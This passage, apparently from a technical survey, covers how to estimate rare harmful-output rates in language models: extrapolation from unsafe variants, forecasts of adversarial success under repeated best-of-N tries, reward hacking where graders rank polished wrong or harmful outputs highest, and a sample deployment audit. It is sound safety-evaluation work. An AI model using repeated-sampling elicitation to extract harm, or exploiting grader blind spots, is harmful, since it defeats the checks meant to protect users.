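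Importance sampling has the same weakness. Suppose a kind of harm has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model but only 1 in 100,000 under the variant. A batch of 500 samples from the variant misses it 99.5% of the time, giving an estimate of zero. In the remaining cases, the one harmful sample has a weight of 10, so the estimate is 2%, which is 200 times too high. Averaged over many batches, the estimates match the true probability, but no single batch gives an estimate close to it.

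*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) tests both approaches on insecure code. It starts with two versions of a model, from before and after training that made insecure code rarer. Reversing the training's effect on token probabilities, then shifting them further the same way, makes insecure code common again.

Their method gets the slope of the line from a single batch of about 1,000 labelled outputs. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, so the slope of its logarithm is

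$$\frac{d}{dw}\log P_w(\text{failure})=E\left[\frac{d}{dw}\log p_w(x)\;\middle|\;x\text{ fails}\right].$$

The token probabilities from the two versions determine how each sampled failure's probability changes with $w$, and the average of these changes is the slope. The estimated failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000, were within a factor of three of the rates from direct sampling in 37 of 41 cases.

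In 12 of the 41 cases, the model wrote whole functions, which can fail in several ways. The table shows five of these, with each estimate divided by the directly measured rate. "Coverage" is the share of the original model's observed failures that also appeared among the failures in the batch.

| Coverage | Extrapolation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
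| 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 97% | 1.9 | 1.1 |

With low coverage, importance sampling was wrong by up to a factor of about 80, and extrapolation was usually much closer. With high coverage, importance sampling was more accurate and extrapolation overestimated.

The mixing formula helps explain why. For any single output, $\log p_w(x)$ curves downward as a function of $w$, so a straight line drawn from one point always overestimates it elsewhere. Failures that the batch misses lead to underestimates instead. These two errors may partly cancel, which would help explain the good extrapolations at zero coverage, but a developer can't count on that for another kind of harm. Checking the coverage would also require the large direct sample that these methods are meant to avoid.

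### Many tries at each prompt

Best-of-$n$ draws many outputs for the same prompt, so a developer also needs to know how the probability of at least one harmful output grows with the number of tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this growth. In that paper, "best-of-N" means repeated attempts that count as a success if any output is harmful, with no grader and no selection.

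They assume that elicitation probabilities vary between prompts according to a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Averaged over prompts, the chance of at least one harmful output in $N$ tries is then approximately

$$A_N\approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to all positive numbers. The power of $N$ comes from the safest prompts. After $N$ tries, the prompts that have produced no harm are mostly those with an elicitation probability below about $1/N$, and under a Beta distribution their share shrinks as $N^{-\alpha}$.

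Feng and colleagues fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the number of harmful outputs in $n$ tries at each prompt. Their preferred forecast then uses the measured $A_n$ and needs only $\alpha$:

$$A_N\approx 1-(1-A_n)\left(\frac nN\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If 74% of prompts produce harm within 100 tries and $\alpha=0.4$, the forecast for 1,000 tries is $1-0.26\times0.1^{0.4}$, or about 90%. A simpler approach is to put each prompt's observed harm rate $p_i$ into $1-(1-p_i)^N$. But that gives zero for the 26% of prompts with no harmful output so far, so the forecast cannot exceed 74%.

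The test used 159 harmful requests and 12 combinations of model, prompting method and judge. Forecasts for 1,000 tries, based on 100 tries, were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for the simpler approach. The largest error was 6 points, and nine of the twelve forecasts were too low.

Harm was common in these tests, where at least 72% of the requests produced it within 1,000 tries. If the typical elicitation probability were 1 in 100,000, a hundred tries per prompt would usually produce no harm, leaving almost no data to fit. The Beta distribution also implies that every prompt eventually produces harm. If some prompts never can, perhaps because a fixed filter blocks the output, the forecast for large $N$ is too high.

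Still, the Beta distribution can give a much tighter ceiling for best-of-$n$ than the average elicitation probability does. With $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=4$, the average is 9%. If every prompt had that probability, 100 tries would almost certainly produce a harmful output, but under the Beta distribution the chance is 74%.

### What the forecasts take for granted

Each of these estimates depends on the set of prompts used. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make this explicit in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* by generating prompts at random from a distribution they define in advance. They estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. If a tenth of the prompts pass a first severity threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and a tenth of those pass a third, the probability of passing all three is 1 in 1,000. The method needs no access to the model's internals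 and can work with as few as 200 evaluations. Changing the prompt distribution changed the probabilities substantially, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates for real use. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues also apply only to prompts like those in their samples.

The methods also need a reliable harm classifier, and false alarms distort the estimate more as harm gets rarer. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless outputs makes a true harm rate of one in a million look about 100 times higher. Importance sampling doesn't remove this problem. In a batch of 500, wrongly flagging one ordinary output with a weight of 1 adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, 20 times a true rate of 1 in 10,000. Missing harmful outputs distorts the estimate less, unless the classifier consistently misses one kind of harm.

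The methods differ most in what they assume about the tail. Jones and colleagues assume the line stays straight for prompts riskier than any they have measured, and Feng and colleagues assume a Beta distribution describes the safest prompts. For a single prompt, logit-path extrapolation assumes a smooth trend between two models. Importance sampling assumes no trend, but it works only if the unsafe model variant produces the harmful outputs that matter under the original model often enough for them to appear in the batch.

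### From a harmful candidate to a harmful winner

Under best-of-$n$, a harmful candidate usually matters only if it wins. For a single prompt, with $A_n$ as the chance that at least one of the $n$ candidates is harmful,

$$H_n=A_n\times P(\text{the winner is harmful}\mid\text{at least one candidate is}).$$

The forecasts estimate only $A_n$. They contain no information about the second factor because none of the studies behind them gave its harmful outputs a proxy score. Wachi and colleagues used a similar split, but for unsafe answers that were common enough to observe directly.

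For rare harm, the reweighted samples from an unsafe variant offer a way to measure it. The exact formula for $H_n$ is $n$ times the average of $y\,u^{n-1}$ over the base model's outputs, where $y$ is the harm label and $u$ the score rank. Importance sampling can estimate that average just as it estimates $p$:

$$\hat H_n=\frac nk\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{Q(x_i)}{R(x_i)}\,y_i\,u_i^{\,n-1}.$$

The developer scores each harmful sample with the reward model and finds its rank among a pool of ordinary outputs from the base model. The pool needs scores but no labels. It should be several times larger than $n$, because raising a rank near 1 to the power $n-1$ greatly magnifies a small error in it.

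Suppose the estimated base harm rate for a prompt is 1 in 10,000 and $n=100$, so the ceiling is about 1%. If score were unrelated to harm, the weighted average of $u^{99}$ over the harmful samples would be 1/100, and selection would leave the harm rate unchanged. If the average is 0.05, $\hat H_{100}=100\times0.0001\times0.05$, or 0.05%, which is five times the base rate but a twentieth of the ceiling.

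If the 200 harmful samples had similar weights, the estimate of 0.05 would come mainly from the 10 or 20 that rank near the top, so its standard error would be roughly a quarter of its value. For $n=10{,}000$, only harmful outputs near the top 1 in 10,000 count, and the 200 samples may include none of them. The variant must therefore produce harmful outputs that also score highly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tunes its variant towards the ideal distribution for estimating $p$, which is proportional to $Q(x)\,y$. The ideal distribution for $H_n$ is proportional to $Q(x)\,y\,u^{n-1}$, so a developer should tune the variant with both the reward model's scores and the harm labels.

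The calculation has to be done for each prompt before averaging. Suppose half the prompts have an any-harm probability of 50%, but their harmful candidates never win. The other half never produce a harmful candidate, but one would always win if it appeared. Multiplying the average any-harm probability (25%) by the average probability of winning (50%) gives 12.5%, while the true harm rate is zero. Estimates of $H_n$ for individual prompts could replace the elicitation probabilities in the method of Jones and colleagues. A line through the ten highest estimates would then forecast the riskiest prompt's probability of harm after selection, although nobody has tested whether those points fall on a straight line.

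## Can tail measurements set a safe number of samples?

A developer who could estimate $H_n$ for each prompt could easily choose the number of samples, but estimating it requires harm labels or an unsafe variant of the model. Some researchers have therefore looked for rules that use only the proxy scores, which every best-of-$n$ system already computes.

### Caution that depends on each prompt's scores

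Hsu and colleagues change how strictly the software selects from one prompt to the next. Their method, Best-of-Tails, works as follows:

1. Draw $N$ outputs and scale their scores $r$ to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Take the top $K=\sqrt N$ scores and compute a Hill estimate from their distances to the maximum, $\hat\kappa=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}}$.
3. Set $\alpha=1+\hat\kappa/(\hat\kappa+\kappa_0)$, where $\kappa_0$ is the median estimate across prompts.
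4. Return one of the $N$ outputs at random, with probability proportional to $\left[1+(\alpha-1)\,r/\lambda\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)}$, where $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of selection.

When $\alpha$ is near 1, the weight is close to $e^{r/\lambda}$ and the method behaves much like best-of-$n$. When $\alpha$ is 2, the weight is $1+r/\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.01$, a value from one of their tests, the exponential weights make an output that scores 1.0 about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.9, while the linear weights make it only 1.1 times as likely.

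A large $\hat\kappa$ (a "heavy tail" in Hsu and colleagues' sense, with many outputs just below the maximum score) makes the method more cautious.

Their argument for caution in this case uses a bound on the lost true value, which grows with the reward model's error $\varepsilon$ multiplied by a distortion factor. This factor measures how unevenly the weights fall on the outputs. For exponential weights and large $\kappa$, they approximate it as $1+1/(4\lambda^2\kappa)$. With $\kappa=10$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the approximation gives 251, but the exact factor in their model is 1.25, because the approximation drops terms that matter when $\lambda$ is small. With the exact values, the exponential weights have the better bound unless $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.21, so the theory supports caution much less strongly than the approximation suggests.

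The experiments are better evidence. They covered three mathematics and science benchmarks with three small language models, plus a set of open-ended prompts, and used four reward models. As $N$ rose to 1,024, the true value often rose and then fell under best-of-$N$ and the exponential weights, while it levelled off early under the linear weights. Best-of-Tails usually reached a higher true value than the linear weights and avoided the decline. It beat every alternative with Mistral-7B on MATH and one of the reward models, but in other settings it only matched best-of-$N$ or the linear weights.

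The Hill estimate is also noisy. With 50 outputs, it uses only seven scores, so its standard error is about 38% of its value. Hsu and colleagues warn about samples of fewer than 50, although they argue in their appendix that about 50 are enough to roughly distinguish the two kinds of tail.

### Stopping when low scorers vary more

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* proposes a rule for when to stop sampling. After each new output, the software fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far. It treats the component with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the incorrect ones. It stops when there are at least 32 outputs, the component with the lower mean has the larger standard deviation, and the number of outputs has reached the $n^*$ given by the crossover formula.

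The paper tested the rule with scores from several reward models, on problems with 10,000 answers each. The table shows accuracy at a planned budget of 8,192 samples, for all problems and for those where best-of-$n$ eventually gets worse.

| Reward model | All problems, no stopping | All problems, early stopping | Worsening problems, no stopping | Worsening problems, early stopping | Samples saved |
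|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The rule saves a lot of computation and barely lowers overall accuracy, but it works less well as a safeguard. On the worsening problems, accuracy at 32 samples had been between 16% and 25%, so early stopping recovered only 29% to 44% of the accuracy lost to further sampling.

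The rule can also confuse the two components. On 11% of problems, incorrect answers had the higher mean score. In most of those cases they also had the larger standard deviation, so more sampling keeps making the result worse and the rule never stops the sampling. In the remaining cases, 1.4% of all problems, the rule may stop just before correct answers begin to get the top score. Requiring the two means to be at least one point apart reduces these cases to 0.4% of all problems. The requirement keeps about 81% of the cases where stopping should help, as they fall from 71% to 57% of all problems. The paper mistakenly describes the 57% as the share of these cases that is kept.

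When a harm is rare, the fit may have no component for it at all, which is a bigger problem than a mislabelled component. If 0.1% of outputs are harmful, a sample of 8,192 contains about eight of them, so the two fitted components will almost certainly describe something else, such as good and mediocre answers.

### Why the scores alone cannot settle the matter

Suppose $f$ is the density of all proxy scores for a prompt, and an output with score $s$ is harmful with probability $g(s)$, where $g$ is any function between 0 and 1 whose average over the outputs is $p$. The harmful outputs then have density $fg/p$ and the harmless ones $f(1-g)/(1-p)$. Weighted by $p$ and $1-p$, these densities add up to $f$ for any such $g$. The probability of harm could therefore fall to 0 or rise to 1 at the top of the ranking without changing the overall distribution of scores.

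A fit to the scores might have a narrow high component and a wide low one. The stopping rule protects the user if the harmful outputs are in the wide component. But the same scores could also arise with the harmful outputs in the narrow component, perhaps because the grader consistently scores their encouraging tone highly. The rule would then stop too early, because further sampling would eventually favour harmless outputs.

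The best reply is that these methods use prior knowledge as well as the scores. Developers train reward models to prefer correct answers, and checks against labels showed that correct answers did score higher on average on most problems. With that established in advance, software can make a different decision for every prompt with almost no extra work, whereas a labelled test usually yields one $n$ for an average prompt. Best-of-Tails can also limit the damage from errors that nobody has identified, because it selects less aggressively. For harm, though, a developer would need labels to check separately that harmful outputs tend to score lower.

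### Labelling the top of the ranking

*Whether or Where?* proposes an audit that uses such labels to measure the tail excess, which is the average true value of the top-ranked outputs minus the average true value of all outputs. A negative tail excess means that the outputs the grader scores highest are worse, on average, than outputs overall.

The paper applied the audit to a public collection of answers from four language models, with 32 answers to each of roughly 500 prompts in each of five tasks. The tasks covered mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, Python programming and instruction following. Thirteen reward models scored the answers, making 65 combinations of task and reward model. The labels recorded whether answers were correct, not whether they were harmful.

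With the tail defined as the top four of the 32 answers, the excess was negative for six pairs, all in the programming task, MBPP+. In the table, rank accuracy is how often a correct answer outscores an incorrect one, and the last column compares accuracy at the best $n$ with accuracy at $n=32$.

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Tail excess, percentage points | Best $n$ | Loss by $n=32$, percentage points |
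|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus, 7B | 54% | $-1.4$ | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama, 8B | 51% | $-2.8$ | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 46% | $-3.9$ | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron, 340B | 48% | $-6.8$ | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 45% | $-11.4$ | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling, 7B | 39% | $-15.7$ | 1 | 16.5 |

For four of the six, the best choice was not to select at all. Size was no protection, since Nemotron was by far the largest of the thirteen. Nor was a light tail necessarily any protection: Kwa and colleagues had found that Starling's scores for a chat model's texts were close to normal, yet here selecting by its scores cost 16.5 points. (The texts and the task were different, so the tail may have been too.)

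Wrong programs near the top of the ranking tended to look polished, in that they were longer and more likely to parse and include documentation. A deliberately crude grader based on verbosity had a negative tail excess on all five tasks, so the audit can detect failures outside programming. None of the thirteen real reward models had a negative tail excess outside programming.

### Does the audit predict where a limit helps?

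A developer who uses the same labels to choose the best $n$ and to judge it will overestimate how good it is, because the winning $n$ owes part of its score to chance. *Whether or Where?* therefore split the prompts for each pair into two halves. If the tail excess was negative in one half, it used that half to choose the best limit on $n$ and tested the limit on the other half. Otherwise it left $n$ at 32. It then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

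Limits chosen this way raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points for the six pairs with bad tails. The average gain across all 65 pairs was only 0.85 points, because selection worked well for almost all the others.

The swap gave 130 tests, and in nine of them the limit chosen from one half reliably improved accuracy in the other. The paper compared three ways of predicting which tests those nine would be. It scored each by its AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher risk than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5.

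| Predictor | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
| Spread of the top scores, without labels | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

Ordinary rank accuracy did almost as well as the tail measurement, and the difference was within the noise. This is unsurprising, because the six reward models above could barely distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones anywhere in the ranking. The audit's advantage over rank accuracy is that it can detect a grader that ranks most outputs well but fails at the top, and this collection contained no clear example of one. With 32 answers per prompt, the test also could not detect a defect confined to the top 1%.

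Still, unlike rank accuracy, the labelled ranking indicates which $n$ to use. The failure of score spread fits the argument about $f$ and $g$, but the interval is wide, so score spread may simply have been uninformative.

The results also depended on which model wrote the programs. The reward model Eurus had a tail excess of $+13.0$ points on programs by Llama-3-8B-Instruct and $-12.7$ on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. For the other five reward models, the sign also changed depending on which model wrote the programs. An audit of one model's outputs can therefore give the wrong result for its successor.

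### The same answers in a different format

Another experiment changed only the reward model's input. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and four reward models scored them. When the input included the question, none of the four showed a reliable decline as $n$ grew.

The researchers then gave the reward models the answers alone. For one of them, Tulu-3 8B, accuracy now peaked at $n=4$ and fell by 6.0 percentage points by $n=256$ (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). Among the top 1% of answers, the tail excess fell from $+5.4$ points to $-3.1$.

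Two further tests suggest that the missing question did not cause the failure in the answers-only condition. When a placeholder replaced the question and the usual chat format stayed in place, the tail excess was $+4.9$ points and there was no reliable decline. Pairing each answer with the wrong question lowered rank accuracy to 61%, close to the 58% for answers alone, but still produced no reliable decline. The answers-only condition had also moved the answer into the part of the input where the user's message normally goes, which probably contributed to the failure.

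A small formatting difference can make a safe $n$ harmful, so an audit has to use the exact input format of the finished product.

### Tuning selection with paired scores

HedgeTune, a procedure by Khalaf and colleagues, also uses labels but needs no estimate of the tail. A developer collects outputs with both a proxy score and a true value, and HedgeTune searches for the selection strength at which the average true value stops rising. For harm under best-of-$n$, treating $n$ as continuous, the condition is

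$$\frac{dH_n}{dn}=E\left[h(u)\left(\frac1n+\log u\right)\right]=0,$$

where $u$ is the winner's rank. The bracket is positive for ranks above $e^{-1/n}$, which is roughly the top $1/n$, and negative below. At a turning point, harm among the highest winners balances harm among the others.

The condition identifies the lowest harm rate only if the rate falls and then rises, with a single turning point. The counterexample to the theorem showed that the rate can have several turning points, so a developer should compute the whole curve from the labelled pool instead of stopping at the first point that satisfies the condition.

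The same procedure can tune softer rules such as best-of-Poisson, which draws $1+m$ outputs and keeps the top scorer, where $m$ is drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its KL divergence exceeds that of the best KL-penalized policy with the same average score by less than 0.01 nats, so it closely approximates ideal RLHF with little compute. The selected output's rank $u$ has density $(\mu u+1)e^{\mu(u-1)}$, which is never more than $\mu+1$, the average number of draws. The harm rate is therefore at most $p$ times that average, the same ceiling as for best-of-$n$.

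*Whether or Where?* compared its limits on $n$ with a soft rule that picks among all 32 answers, giving more weight to higher-ranked ones. The soft rule also used labels to set its strength. Both methods gained 9.2 points for the six pairs with bad tails. Once a developer has labels, the choice between a lower $n$ and softer selection seems to matter little.

### Pessimistic selection and a defence of best-of-n

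Huang and colleagues counter overoptimization by penalizing large probability ratios, and their approach also has a version that needs no training. This version, pessimistic selection, returns each output with probability roughly proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold. Best-of-Tails takes its linear weights from this method. Like the sampling method QAlign, pessimistic selection approaches a fixed target distribution as the number of samples grows.

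With linear weights and scores between 0 and 1, the target makes no output more than $1/m$ times as probable as the base model does, where $m$ is the average score. If the average score is 0.5, the harm rate can at most double. But the early levelling-off in the experiments by Hsu and colleagues showed that the rule loses much of the benefit of a good grader.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues that the earlier analysis should have judged best-of-$N$ by its win rate instead of average true value. The win rate is the chance that the selected output is better than a random output from the base model. The paper also measures the reward model's error as the share of pairs the model ranks wrongly, which fits how developers train reward models and how best-of-$N$ uses them. By these standards, best-of-$N$ with a well-chosen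 $N$ is optimal, and pessimistic selection can do arbitrarily worse.

This defends best-of-$N$ well for ordinary quality but poorly for rare harm, because a win rate counts every loss equally, however bad. Suppose 0.1% of outputs are harmful, and the grader ranks everything correctly except that it puts the harmful outputs at the top instead of the bottom. It then misranks only the pairs with exactly one harmful output, 0.2% of all pairs. This grader would score very well on almost any benchmark, yet best-of-1,000 returns a harmful output 63% of the time.

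Sriraman and Block agree that a large $N$ still leads to reward hacking, and propose a variant whose performance does not decay as $N$ grows. It penalizes the divergence

$$\mathcal E_M(P\,\|\,Q)=\max_A\left[P(A)-M\,Q(A)\right],$$

the largest amount by which any set $A$ of outputs exceeds $M$ times its base probability. If $A$ is the set of harmful outputs, it follows that the harm rate is at most $Mp+\mathcal E_M$. This makes the divergence far more useful against rare harm than the KL divergence.

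### Random choice among the top few

A quantilizer limits the probability ratio more simply. To approximate one, the software draws $N$ outputs, keeps the top fraction $q=m/N$ by score and returns one of those $m$ at random.

The resulting ceiling on harm has a short proof. Any given draw is harmful with probability $p$. If it makes the top $m$, the software returns it with probability $1/m$, and otherwise never. So the chance that this draw is harmful and gets returned is at most $p/m$, whatever the grader does. Adding this up over the $N$ draws gives

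$$P(\text{returned output is harmful})\le N\times\frac pm=\frac pq.$$

The proof doesn't assume anything about tails or require independent draws. Best-of-$n$ is the case $m=1$, which gives the familiar ceiling $np$. Unlike in best-of-$n$, a developer can hold $q$ fixed while drawing more outputs. The table assumes a base harm rate of 1 in 10,000 and a grader that ranks every harmful output at the top.

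| Draws | Harm rate, best-of-$n$ | Average rank, best-of-$n$ | Ceiling on harm, random choice from top 1% | Average rank, random choice from top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.990 | 1% | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.9990 | 1% | 0.995 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.9999 | 1% | 0.995 |

This method lowers the average rank and wastes computation, since a thousand draws with $q=0.01$ reach only the average rank of best-of-181. If the grader is accurate even at the highest scores, best-of-1,000 is better.

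The tail excess also applies directly to a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top $q$ of outputs, because the average true value of those outputs is the quantilizer's expected true value. In the six bad programming cases, even a random choice from the top four of 32 answers was less accurate on average than a random choice from all 32.

To use the ceiling, a developer still needs an upper limit on $p$. If 100,000 labelled outputs include no harmful ones, $p$ is below 0.003% by the rule of three. Setting $q=3\%$ then guarantees a harm rate below 0.1%, and best-of-33 has nearly the same guarantee.

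### An audit for one deployment

Suppose a company plans to launch a coding assistant that can draw up to 64 programs per request. It wants fewer than 0.5% of the returned programs to contain a forbidden kind of security flaw, and it has reliable but expensive reviewers. It could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 3,000 requests typical of expected use. Draw 64 programs for each, with the final model and input format, and score all 192,000.
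2. For each request, label the first program drawn, the top scorer of the first eight and the top scorer of all 64. Some of these coincide, so the work takes about 8,250 labels instead of 9,000.
3. Choose the $n$ whose upper confidence limit is acceptable.
4. Test that $n$ alone on 3,000 new requests, labelling only the winners.

The labels might come out like this:

| $n$ | Flawed winners out of 3,000 | Harm rate | 95% upper limit |
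|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.60% | 0.89% |
| 8 | 6 | 0.20% | 0.39% |
| 64 | 12 | 0.40% | 0.65% |

Only $n=8$ meets the target, so the evidence supports $n=8$ but not yet $n=64$. The company hasn't shown that best-of-64 is worse than best-of-8, because chance could easily produce the difference between 6 and 12.

The company chose $n=8$ for its low count, so that count is probably a little lower than the true rate would give on average. The fourth step therefore uses new requests. The confirmation succeeds if at most eight of the 3,000 new winners have the flaw. If the true rate is 0.2%, this happens about 85% of the time. The whole audit takes about 11,250 labels.

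The ceilings would not have been enough in this case, because with a base harm rate of about 0.6%, the ceiling $np$ for $n=8$ is 4.8%, far above the target. Measurement works better because the flaw is common enough to count. If the company is willing to generate 64 draws per request, it could also test a random choice from the top eight of 64, which has the same ceiling as best-of-8 but raises the average rank from 0.89 to 0.93.

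Labelling winners is less useful for a much rarer harm, such as code that erases a user's disk. If none of the 6,000 winners at $n=8$ does this, the company knows only that the rate is below 0.05%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, it would have to rely on the ceiling instead, which means showing that the base rate is below 1 in 8 million. Direct labelling can't do that at any reasonable cost. Importance sampling from an unsafe variant might, if the variant produces that kind of harm often enough.

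A successful audit still leaves several things unknown. The labels give no information about $n$ above 64, and the limits apply only to requests like those in the sample. If the reviewers miss half of all flaws, every limit doubles, and 0.39% becomes 0.78%, which is above the target. The audit could also miss a defect confined to the top 1 in 10,000 outputs, though at $n=8$ such a defect can add at most 0.08 percentage points to the flaw rate. A new version of the coding model or the reward model could change which programs score highest, so the company would have to repeat at least the fourth step after each update.
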